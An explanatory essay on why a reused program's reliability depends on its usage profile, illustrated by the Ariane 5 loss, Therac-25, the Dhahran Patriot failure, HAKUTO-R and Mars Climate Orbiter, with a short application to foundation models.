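# Reusing proven software under a new usage profile, from Ariane 5 to foundation models

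## Why a reliability figure belongs to a program and its use

Software reuse means building all or part of an existing program into a new system. Engineers do it to save work, and because a program that has run for years without trouble looks safer than new code. But that record is sometimes poor evidence of how the program will perform in the new system. The first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, failed in 1996 with software that had flown on Ariane 4. Reliability depends on how people use a program as well as on its code, so a program with a good record can become unreliable when its use changes, even if its code stays the same.

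The standard definition of software reliability, from the American National Standards Institute, is the probability that a program will run without failure for a specified time "in a specified environment". *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts this wording for AI. Engineers tend to leave out the environment when they speak of a product's reliability, but Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that they mean its reliability in a particular environment. He gives the example of operating systems, whose reliability can differ greatly from one site to another.

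### Fixed faults and uncertain demands

It may not be obvious why software has a failure probability. A pump fails because its parts wear, and they wear at different rates, but a program has no parts that wear. Given the same input in the same state, it always does the same thing, so if it fails once, it will fail every time those conditions recur until someone corrects it. Engineers call such failures "systematic" to distinguish them from the "random" failures of hardware.

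Littlewood thinks this pair of words is misleading, because "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure once the right input arrives, but not when that input will arrive. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) attribute the uncertainty to not knowing which possible inputs would make the program fail and not knowing which inputs it will receive next. Someone who knew both could predict the failures without using probabilities. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, formalize this idea in a model where the output at each step is a fixed function of all the inputs so far, and all the randomness comes from the inputs.

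A program sometimes crashes one day and runs correctly the next with what seems to be the same input. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to unrecorded conditions, such as the load on the machine or data that an earlier job left in memory, and they count those conditions as part of the input.

### The terms

A *demand* is one occasion on which a system has to do its job. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) starts from the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, which monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux and has to shut the reactor down when they leave the safe range. Each departure from that range is one demand. If a program runs continuously, the engineer has to divide its work into demands, such as single flights or telephone calls. Since the program's response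 can depend on what came before, one demand may have to include a sequence of inputs.

A *failure* occurs when the system does not deliver what its users required. A *fault* is a defect in the code or design that causes a failure only when some demand triggers it. The *oracle* is the procedure that decides whether an outcome counts as a failure. It may be a person or another program, and it can miss real failures or report false ones. The reactor's oracle is simple because every simulated accident should end in a shutdown. A language model that drafts emails is harder to judge because the right tone depends partly on what the user wants (Zhao, 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*).

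A *demand class* is a group of demands that the engineer counts together. Each demand must fall into exactly one class, and the classes work best when the demands within each are about equally hard. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, therefore sorts demands by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available for it. The *operational profile*, or profile, lists the classes with the probability of each. A profile is useful because, as Musa and Ackerman (1989) explained in *Quantifying Software Validation*, some inputs come up more often than others, even though nobody can predict the exact next one.

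The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to its reliability, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Littlewood reproduces figures that Adams published in 1984 on nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Only about one in a hundred, and fewer in some products, would cause a failure every nineteen months or so. Zhao calculates that correcting a hundred of the 5,000-year faults removes 0.02 failures a year, while correcting a single fault that causes a failure every five years removes 0.2.

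Even those intervals reflect how IBM's customers used the products. Littlewood and Strigini define the size of a fault as the probability that a randomly chosen demand will trigger it, and that probability changes with the usage profile. Cheung observed in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (1980) that users can get reliable service from a program with known errors if their work never uses the defective parts. Another user of the same program may use those parts every day.

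### The weighted sum

The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the next demand, drawn from a stated profile, ends in failure. Suppose the profile has m classes. Let pᵢ be the probability that a demand belongs to class i, and let qᵢ be the probability that a demand of that class ends in failure. Then the probability of failure on demand, Q, is

Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

The p's describe the user, and the q's describe the program and the oracle's criteria for failure. The formula also holds for a language model that picks its words partly at random and so may fail on a demand one time and succeed the next.

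To see how much the p's can matter, suppose a program reads invoices and enters the amounts into a company's accounts. It never fails on typed invoices, but it fails on one scanned invoice in a thousand and one handwritten invoice in five. A wholesaler and a builder both buy it.

| Kind of invoice | Failure probability | Wholesaler's share | Adds to wholesaler's Q | Builder's share | Adds to builder's Q |
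|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0 | 0.899 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scanned | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| Handwritten | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| All | | 1 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.0204 |

The builder's failure probability is 68 times the wholesaler's, although both run identical code. Over a thousand invoices, the wholesaler has about a three in four chance of seeing no failures, while the builder should expect about twenty.

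Testing the program on an even blend of the two customers' invoices would not help the vendor much either. The result would be 0.01035, about 34 times too high for the wholesaler and only half of what the builder will see. Littlewood and Strigini similarly warn that a tester of word processors or spreadsheets can make up a profile for the average user, but there may be no such user, and the reliability that actual users experience may be far from the computed figure.

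It is less clear how much harm a wrong profile does in practice. In theory, it can move the estimate anywhere between 0 and 1. Some authors expect the likely errors in a profile to cause only small errors in the estimate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, who thought in 1997 that there was too little experience for a tester to know in advance which approximations were safe. The formula shows that the mix makes no difference if the program fails equally often in every class. The invoice program's failure probabilities range from 0 to 0.2 across the three kinds of invoice, so its overall figure depends on the mix but always stays within that range.

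The weighted sum also makes it easy to recalculate the figure for a new user by keeping the q's and putting in the new p's. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this where the failure probability within each class stays the same. Yet three years later Littlewood wrote that nobody could at that time test a program in one environment and use reliability models to predict how it would do in another. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, still listed this dependence on one profile among the main problems of reliability testing. The two positions are compatible because the recalculation needs a separate failure probability for each class, and a service record often gives only the total. A wholesaler who knows only that about one invoice in 3,300 goes wrong cannot work out the builder's figure. The same record would also fit a program that fails on 0.0003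 of every kind of invoice, which would be just as reliable for the builder.

### What can change when software moves

A new use for a program can mean any of three changes, and each affects the weighted sum differently.

The new use may bring *a new mix of familiar demands*, as it does for the builder if the program has served only wholesalers so far. Only the p's change, so anyone who has the q's can calculate the new figure.

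A new usage profile may bring demands the program has never met before. Suppose the builder starts to receive invoices in Greek. The sum now includes an extra class of invoice, and nobody has measured the program's failure probability on it. The program's record on other invoices can't supply that probability, however good it is. Someone has to test the program on Greek invoices, or find another reason to think it can read them.

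Or there may be *a change in the surrounding system*, which can alter the q's even when the program and the demands stay the same. The change can affect what counts as a failure. If the old accounts ignored the currency on an invoice and the new ones use it, a wrong currency becomes a failure. The change can also remove something that used to catch mistakes, such as a clerk who checked every large payment. The program's good record at the old company may be due in large part to that clerk's checks.

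The three often occur together. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, invents a temperature sensor with a clean record in plants where the air is normally around 100°C. Occasionally a fault there heats the air to 500°C for some hours, after which the operators shut the plant down, inspect the sensor and start up again. A new customer's plant gets that hot for a few hours every day. The supplier has also had to replace some supporting chips, and in these conditions the new ones send the sensor's software more error signals, sometimes four at once, which it has never had to handle before. The third time four arrive at once, the space for recording them overflows and the software crashes. The shutdowns in the old plants had always restarted the software before an overflow could happen. In the new plant, the sensor fails dangerously about once every two weeks.

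In the new use in Ladkin's story, extreme heat has gone from rare to daily, four simultaneous error signals are new, and the shutdowns that used to hide the fault no longer happen. An assessor had accepted this use as "sufficiently similar" to the old one because every condition lay within the sensor's specification. Ladkin adds that nobody can tell which failures are dangerous by examining the sensor alone. The dangerous failure might be a wrong reading or a gap in the readings, and only an analysis of the whole system can show which.

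### Proven in use, and foundation models

*Proven in use* is the argument that a component is reliable enough for a new system because it has served well in earlier ones. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, accepts the argument under demanding conditions. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists among them evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable". But according to Schäbe and Braband, engineers need the argument when a product will go into a different environment from the one its makers had in mind, which is when comparability is in doubt.

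A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on broad data and reused, with or without adaptation, in many products. A *deployer* is an organisation that builds the model into a product or service and puts it to use. Each deployer relies on the model for a different mix of tasks from the one its developer measured it on.

The invoice arithmetic applies to these models too. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A deployer that counts wrong answers as failures would see a failure rate of about 13% if nine in ten of its questions resembled the easier set and the rest resembled the harder one, and about 41% if the proportions were reversed. The deployer may not know these proportions before launch, and the developer is even less likely to.

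For both rockets and language models, the question is how far a good record under one usage profile justifies relying on the same software under another, especially when the people relying on it know little about either profile.

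## How Ariane 5 was lost to software that worked on Ariane 4

Ariane 5 was a European satellite launcher, the successor to Ariane 4. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its first launch, it swerved, broke up and exploded close to the launch pad at Kourou in French Guiana. The accident cost about 370 million dollars and delayed the programme by a year, according to Le Lann's *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), a study from the French computing institute INRIA. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an independent board of inquiry. Its report of 19 July, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996), traces the loss to a single number that grew too large for the space the software had for it. The software came from Ariane 4, where that number had always stayed small enough.

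### The flight

An inertial reference system, or SRI after its French name, measures a rocket's motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers. Its computer calculates angles and velocities from the readings and sends them to the on-board computer, which steers the rocket by swivelling the nozzles of the two boosters and the main engine. Ariane 5 carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup. Their design, and especially their software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

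Each SRI calculated a quantity called *horizontal bias*, which indicates how precisely the unit is aligned and depends on the horizontal velocity it senses. The program converted this quantity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 accelerated harder than Ariane 4 at the start and followed a different trajectory, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias became too large for the integer.

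The failed conversion raised an *exception*, the signal a program gives when it cannot carry out an operation. This conversion had no protection of its own, so the SRI followed its general rule for exceptions and shut down its processor. The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason. The on-board computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle.

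The times below run from H0, the start of the main engine's ignition sequence.

| Seconds from H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The SRIs enter flight mode, with 50 seconds of alignment still to run |
| about 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The backup SRI shuts down |
| about 36.75 | The active SRI shuts down and sends diagnostic data |
| about 37 | The booster nozzles, and then the main engine's, start to swivel to their limits |
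| about 39 | The rocket breaks up and the self-destruct system fires |
| 47 | Alignment would have ended |

The diagnostic data described the active unit's failure, but the on-board computer processed them as flight data and calculated that the rocket was pointing the wrong way. It commanded a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred, and the nozzles swung as far as they could. The rocket turned until it was meeting the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system, as designed.

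The evidence for this sequence is strong. Searchers recovered both SRIs from the area around the pad, and the units' memories still held the details of the failure. The Inquiry Board found that the code was consistent with those details. Engineers then ran the SRI software on the ground using flight 501's actual trajectory, and the same chain of events followed.

If each flight counts as one demand on the software, Ariane 5 flights were a class of demand it had never handled. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the horizontal bias could not come near the limit while the conversion was running, so the fault added nothing to the probability of failure, and more flights would not have revealed it. The same fault would have destroyed practically every rocket on Ariane 5's trajectory.

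### Why the conversion was running at all

The conversion was part of the alignment function, which prepares an SRI before launch. The function finds the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. Both calculations assume that the rocket is standing still in a known place. Once the rocket moves, the function treats the movement as sensor error, and its results become meaningless. On Ariane 5, the results served no purpose after lift-off.

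The function nevertheless ran for about 40 seconds of the flight because of a requirement that engineers had written more than ten years earlier for the countdown of previous Ariane rockets. On Ariane 4, the SRI entered flight mode nine seconds before H0. Five seconds before H0, the rocket began operations that took several hours to reset. If controllers halted the countdown between those two moments, they might still launch the same day, but a normal alignment took 45 minutes or more, and the launch window might close in the meantime. The engineers therefore kept alignment running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, long enough for the ground equipment to take back full control of the rocket. The controllers could then restart the countdown without a new alignment. They used this feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

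Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the team kept it "for commonality reasons". The Inquiry Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless a change was necessary. This caution was reasonable. *Ariane 5* (Nuseibeh, 1997) points out that changing software can introduce errors. But leaving the code unchanged did not preserve its reliability on Ariane 5's different trajectory. The horizontal bias exceeded its limit about ten seconds before the function would have switched itself off.

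### The decisions that left the fault in place

The SRI's designers knew that a conversion of this kind could fail. They also had a target of using no more than 80% of the SRI computer's capacity, and every additional check takes processing time. They therefore analysed each operation that could raise an exception, found seven variables that might be too large to convert to an integer, and protected four of them.

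A French article on software disasters, *bogues de logiciel et bogues de management 737 max et autres catastrophes*, reproduces the simple check that protected a related variable in the SRI's code, the vertical bias. Before storing the value in 16 bits, the program checks whether it fits. It stores 32,767 if the value is too large and −32,768 if it is too far below zero. In either case the stored number is wrong, but the program carries on. The same check on the horizontal bias would probably have saved the flight, because nobody needed that number any more.

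The designers left the other three variables unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large margin of safety would keep them in range. They were wrong about the horizontal bias. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it, and concluded that nobody had fully understood what values the variable could reach if alignment continued after lift-off. Outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the mistake because the source code did not refer to a justification and the number of project documents obscured the assumption. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed on which variables to protect, so the mistake was not one programmer's oversight.

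The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the SRI's requirements and specification, an omission the Board considered even more important. Tests of the SRI on its own followed that specification. They exposed the unit to harsher environmental conditions than expected on Ariane 5, but none took it through the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have run such a test on the ground by feeding in simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The Board was confident that this would have exposed the fault.

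There was another opportunity at the facility where the prime contractor simulated complete flights. The original plan was to connect real SRIs to the simulation and feed them artificial sensor signals. In 1992 the team decided to use software models of the SRIs instead, for four reasons:

- The equipment tests should already have fully qualified the SRIs.
- The electronics that produced the artificial signals were not precise enough to test the navigation software properly.
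- A model can simulate a unit's failures, and a real unit cannot.
- The SRI worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulation in steps of six, which made them harder to connect and might have reduced precision further.

The Inquiry Board accepted that these arguments were technically valid, but thought the team had taken a definite risk by assuming that separate qualification, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the SRI for Ariane 5. The Board thought a less precise simulation with the real units would have been better, because a system test is meant to check the whole system for its particular application.

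Neither set of tests included both the SRI and the trajectory. The equipment tests left out the trajectory. The system tests covered many normal and degraded versions of it but left out the SRI, which the team justified partly by pointing to the equipment tests.

### Why the backup gave no protection

A backup protects against failures that are unlikely to happen to both units at once. The probability that units A and B both fail is

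P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Suppose a random hardware defect disables each unit on one flight in a thousand, and these defects occur independently. Both units then fail on one flight in a million. But both run the same program and sense the same movement, so a software fault that disables one will almost certainly disable the other. The backup therefore adds almost no protection against software faults.

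Further copies would not have helped either because, as Le Lann points out, identical units all fail when conditions trigger a design fault they share. He recommends that designers either prove that the system has no such faults or use units that differ in design. The second remedy might not have saved flight 501, because two suppliers writing different programs would still have worked from the same specification, which required alignment to continue after lift-off and omitted the trajectory. Both might have decided that the horizontal bias needed no protection.

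The Inquiry Board attributed the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. If an exception means that a processor has broken, it makes sense to stop it and let the backup take over. On flight 501 both processors were healthy, but the rule switched them off because of an error in a calculation that no longer mattered. Neither could restart in flight, because working out the rocket's attitude again after a shutdown is too difficult. The Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available estimates.

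Le Lann found that the use of two units also assumed a failed unit would go silent. A system needs f + 1 units to withstand f silent failures, but at least 2f + 1 if failed units may send wrong data, so that the correct units can outvote them. The two SRIs could therefore cover one silent failure, but not a unit that sent misleading data, as the active SRI did. Le Lann acknowledged that a third identical unit would not have saved flight 501, but he saw a danger for later flights.

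### Declared limits, and a presumption of fault

The Inquiry Board made two recommendations that apply to any reused component. First, it wanted every mission-critical device to have a mandatory declaration of its *operating limits*, the inputs and conditions for which it was designed and tested. The SRI's specification set out what the unit had to do but not the restrictions created by its design, such as the largest horizontal bias it could handle. The Board believed that declaring these limits would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Second, it recommended that reviewers identify the assumptions in the code about the values it receives and check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

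In an online discussion of the accident, Wes Groleau, a software engineer at Hughes Defense Communications, supported declarations like this but warned that any list of the restrictions that follow from a design is almost bound to be incomplete. Designers cannot list restrictions they have never thought of, though the SRI's designers had considered the horizontal bias and could have listed it.

The Board also found that the Ariane programme treated software as correct until it was shown to be at fault. It recommended that engineers instead assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct. Under this rule, the decision to leave reused code unchanged also needs evidence. The Ariane 5 team would have had to show that the alignment function was safe on the new trajectory before keeping it for commonality with Ariane 4.

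Le Lann agrees with the Board's presumption but points out that correctness depends on what the engineers check the software against. He argues that flight 501 would have failed in the same way even if they had proved every module correct against the specifications they had. The presumption would have helped only together with the Board's separate recommendation to put trajectory data into the specifications and test requirements.

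### The dispute over the lesson

Software specialists soon disagreed about what kind of error this was. Nuseibeh had heard five explanations, which blamed programming, design, requirements, testing and project management. He considered all five valid, and repeated a colleague's remark that researchers had proposed them while practitioners were much less keen to accept the blame.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the failure a "reuse specification error". They proposed attaching a *contract* to every reusable piece of software. A contract includes a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which states what the software will then deliver. Their precondition for the Ariane code was that the horizontal bias must not exceed a stated maximum, and they wrote it in Eiffel, a programming language from Meyer's own company that has contracts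 built in. They answered "probably yes" to the question of whether this would have prevented the crash. The main benefit, they expected, would come from reviewers, who would have compared each precondition with the way Ariane 5 used the code. Automatic checks during testing might also have caught the error.

Parts of Jézéquel and Meyer's account do not match the Inquiry Board's findings. They say that the designers' analysis of the horizontal bias was right for Ariane 4. Its conclusion did hold for that rocket, but the Board found no sign that the designers had used trajectory data to reach it. The designers knew the largest number that fits in the integer, and a contract could have recorded it. But they did not know how large the horizontal bias could become in flight, and a contract would not have supplied that figure. Jézéquel and Meyer also describe the shutdown as the usual result of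 an exception that nobody had provided for, whereas the Board found that the specification required the shutdown. So even if the contract had been checked automatically in flight, a violation would have raised an exception and the SRI would still have shut down. Jézéquel and Meyer themselves thought that the limit on processor load would probably have ruled out such checks in flight.

The most detailed reply came from Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software for military aircraft since 1984. His *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997) begins by showing that the proposed precondition was wrong. It applied to an integer, but flight 501 failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, before the program would have reached the check. The precondition also set no lower limit, although a large enough negative number would have caused the same failure.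 Jézéquel and Meyer had written it after the accident, knowing which variable mattered, so Garlington could reasonably doubt that the original programmers would have done better.

Garlington's more important objection is that reviewers would have needed to know how fast Ariane 5 would be moving, which the partners had deliberately left out of the SRI's specification. The company that built the SRI might not have had the right experts either, because the fault appeared only when the unit operated as part of the whole rocket. Checks during testing would not have helped, since no test put the real SRI through the new trajectory. He concluded that an integrated system test would have exposed the fault without any change to the code. The Board's findings support him on the missing data and the value of the test. They support his low opinion of written limits less, because the Board believed that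 declaring the SRI's limits would have revealed the problem.

David Gillon's reply to Meyer in 2000 helps explain why the Board could endorse written limits while Garlington doubted that contracts in the code would work. Gillon observed that the Ariane 5 team had reused the whole inertial unit rather than a software module. The engineers who chose the unit had no need to read its code, and a precondition on one of its internal variables would have meant little to them. To be useful, the limit had to appear in the unit's specification, in terms that someone could compare with a trajectory, such as the greatest horizontal velocity the unit could tolerate during its first 40 seconds of flight. The Board asked for limits at this level.

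The two sides later disagreed about what the original article had claimed. On 13 August 1997, Garlington posted an exchange that included Meyer's description of Design by Contract as "a necessary condition to avoid more Ariane-like failures". Two days later, Meyer denied that the article had presented contracts as the only method that could have found the fault, and said that such a claim would be silly. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language of the SRI software, thought that clear interfaces were a good idea but that almost any extra care at this point would have prevented the crash, and he found the case for Eiffel unconvincing. Jézéquel replied on the same page that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. This claim is weaker than "probably yes", and the Board's findings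 support it, provided that the specification includes the component's limits.

Gérard Le Lann argued that the software was the wrong place to look for the cause. The space needed to store the horizontal bias depends on the rocket's speed, which programmers have no authority over, so he thought the engineers responsible for the whole system should have supplied the range of possible values. He added that a purpose-built chip doing the same conversion with the same 16-bit limit would have failed in the same way, and investigators would have called it a hardware error. In a later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, he reduced the explanation to one root cause, that nobody had specified that alignment should stop after lift-off. Only someone who knew Ariane 5's design could have known that it should. The title refers to an imaginary rocket with Ariane 5's technology and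 a need for alignment after lift-off. Nobody had intended to build such a rocket, but Le Lann considered Flight 501 its only flight. Peter Ladkin, whose story of the temperature sensor illustrated the same danger, calls this argument compelling in his overview, *The Ariane 5 Failure*.

Many of the Inquiry Board's findings support Le Lann. The alignment function had no purpose in flight, and several partners had jointly made the system-level decision to leave out the trajectory. His criticism of the Board is less fair. In its formal statement of the cause, the Board blamed "specification and design errors in the software", but it also criticised the analysis and testing of the complete flight control system. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), which presented the findings, also cites "shortcomings in the system approach concerning the software".

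Le Lann also goes too far in clearing the programmers and in naming a single root cause. The designers had identified the horizontal bias as a risk and then misjudged it, so they did more to cause the failure than follow an incomplete specification. He also writes that the value of the horizontal bias determined the commands to the nozzles, whereas the Board described it as an indicator of alignment precision and found that the fatal commands came from the diagnostic data. Switching off alignment at lift-off would have prevented this failure, but leaving it on was not the only cause. The partners separately agreed to omit the trajectory, and if they had included it, the tests would probably have found the fault.

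The public report may not be enough to settle who should have known what. The Board put further technical detail in a report with restricted circulation, and Ladkin (2005) says in *Ariane notes* that a paper by Board member Colin O'Halloran contains relevant information missing from the public one.

Nuseibeh classed the accident as a failure of risk management. He thought that leaving the variable unprotected was the right decision when processor load was the main concern, and that it became wrong when the requirements changed and nobody reviewed it. The Board's findings cast some doubt on whether the original decision was right, since the designers had not checked the variable against a trajectory even for Ariane 4. Either way, it was wrong to keep the variable unprotected on Ariane 5 without a review. The move to a new rocket was an obvious time for one, but a reviewer would first have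 had to find the decision among the documents.

ESA announced corrections that drew on several of these explanations. Engineers would switch off alignment after lift-off, stop the SRI from shutting down its processor when it detected a fault, and test the SRI's electronics with real trajectories. ESA also promised a better exchange of information between equipment makers and the system's designers. The makers would explain how their equipment behaves, including when it fails, and the designers would explain how it would be used in flight.

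## Other failures of reused software, by what had changed

Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4 software on a trajectory that Ariane 4 had never flown. Other software has failed after engineers removed a safeguard, ran it for longer, used it over different terrain, replaced one of its equations or gave it more control over the machine. In most of the five cases below, engineers had also changed the code or the design, so the new use only partly explains those failures.

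### A removed safeguard: Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died.

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reported that AECL adapted the Therac-25's software from the Therac-6 and borrowed routines for electron treatment from the Therac-20. AECL and a French company had developed both earlier machines by adding a computer to older designs that could work without one. The computer was a convenience, and the machines kept their hardware interlocks, which prevented treatment if something was set wrongly. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all the interlocks.

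A fault in the routine for entering prescriptions caused two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. After the operator entered the beam's type and energy, the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the program checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. If an operator corrected the entry and returned to the command line within the eight seconds, as practised operators could, the machine could end up set partly for the old prescription and partly for the new one. AECL reproduced the error and measured a dose of 25,000 rads, more than a hundred times a normal treatment dose.

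After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the Therac-25's fault in his Therac-20. He had noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week, and then ran for months without trouble. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of corrections triggered the same fault and blew the fuses. On the Therac-20, separate circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance.

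In the Therac-25, the system around the software had changed. The Therac-20 had the same software fault, but its interlocks kept the fault from injuring anyone. AECL did not carry all of those interlocks over to the Therac-25. Its 1983 safety analysis of the new machine left out software errors, partly on the grounds that testing and field use had reduced them. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no justification for the figure.

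The missing interlocks explain the Tyler accidents well, since the same fault was harmless on machines that still had them, but they may not explain all six accidents. AECL blamed a faulty switch for an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, and investigators could not reproduce the conditions behind the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. Leveson and Turner also blame poor software engineering throughout, and warn that fixing one fault after another would not have made the machine safe.

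### Longer running time: the Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, explained the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to operate for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the Army kept batteries in fixed positions against Scuds, which fly at about five times the speed of sound. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

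When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where it will appear next and looks only there, in an area called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time since the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer had only 24 bits to store it. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was

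0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

which is too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the calculated time was therefore behind by

360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

In GAO's figures, the error grows steadily with running time. The last column scales an Israeli measurement (a 20% shift after eight hours) in proportion to running time.

| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as share of range gate |
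|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The distances are for a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. At either speed, the battery was far beyond its limit, because a Patriot loses its target once the shift reaches 50%, after about 20 hours.

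Restarting the system reset the clock and took no more than 90 seconds. The Army had the Israeli data two weeks before the attack but never used them to calculate how long a battery could safely run. Officials assumed other users did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. They also had little recorded data on how American crews used the Patriot, because US commanders had decided against data recorders, fearing they might shut the system down. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

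Skeel pointed out that this explanation is incomplete. The range gate depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, which hardly matters. But programmers had modified the software to cope with fast missiles by adding a more accurate time conversion, and they had put it in only some of the about half a dozen places that needed it. The program therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the full error of 0.3433 seconds went into the result.

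According to Skeel, the old code could have run for 100 hours without this problem, and the modified code would have been safe for the few hours the designers had planned. The failure required both the incomplete modification and the long run. The clock reading is part of the program's input, so a Scud arriving after 100 hours was a new kind of demand, even if an identical missile had arrived in the first hour. A working range gate might not have saved the soldiers, because Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

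### New terrain: HAKUTO-R

HAKUTO-R Mission 1 was the Japanese company ispace's first attempt to land on the Moon, on 26 April 2023. The lander had never flown, so ispace carried over a design and a test plan but no service record. The company completed the critical design review in February 2021 and later changed the landing site.

According to the company's own analysis, published a month after the attempt (ispace, 2023), the new route took the lander over a cliff about three kilometres high on the rim of a crater, and its measured altitude rose sharply. The measurement was correct, according to Mehta in *Moon Monday #129*. But it was so far from the software's estimate that a filter rejected it as a sensor fault, and the software ignored the sensor from then on. The lander slowed to less than one metre a second, as planned for touchdown, while it was still about five kilometres up. It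 kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

The crater rim was a new demand, and nobody had properly tested the software for it. ispace had run many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along the route. Like the shutdown rule on Ariane 5, the filter was a precaution against broken hardware, and it discarded good data for a similar reason.

ispace calls the change of site a major contributing factor, which seems fair, although the published analysis does not establish that the lander would have succeeded at the original site. The company also had more than two years after the review in which to simulate the new approach. Choosing a new site did not have to cause a crash, but it made the earlier test plan inadequate.

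### A changed interface: Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, as it was about to enter Mars orbit. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to remove the wheels' built-up spin. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course, so software on the ground calculated the effect for the navigators.

According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), this software gave its results in pound-seconds, while the navigators' program expected newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor. They had planned the spacecraft's first close pass at 226 kilometres above Mars. Later estimates put it at 57 kilometres, and the spacecraft could not have survived below 80.

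The ground software came from Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier NASA orbiter. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* reports the developers' explanation of the error. The Surveyor's thruster equation included the 4.45 conversion, but the conversion was hard to spot and had no clear comment. The new spacecraft had thrusters of a different size, so the team replaced the equation with one from the supplier, in English units, and left out the conversion. The acceptance test missed the mistake because the expected results, worked out by hand, contained the same error.

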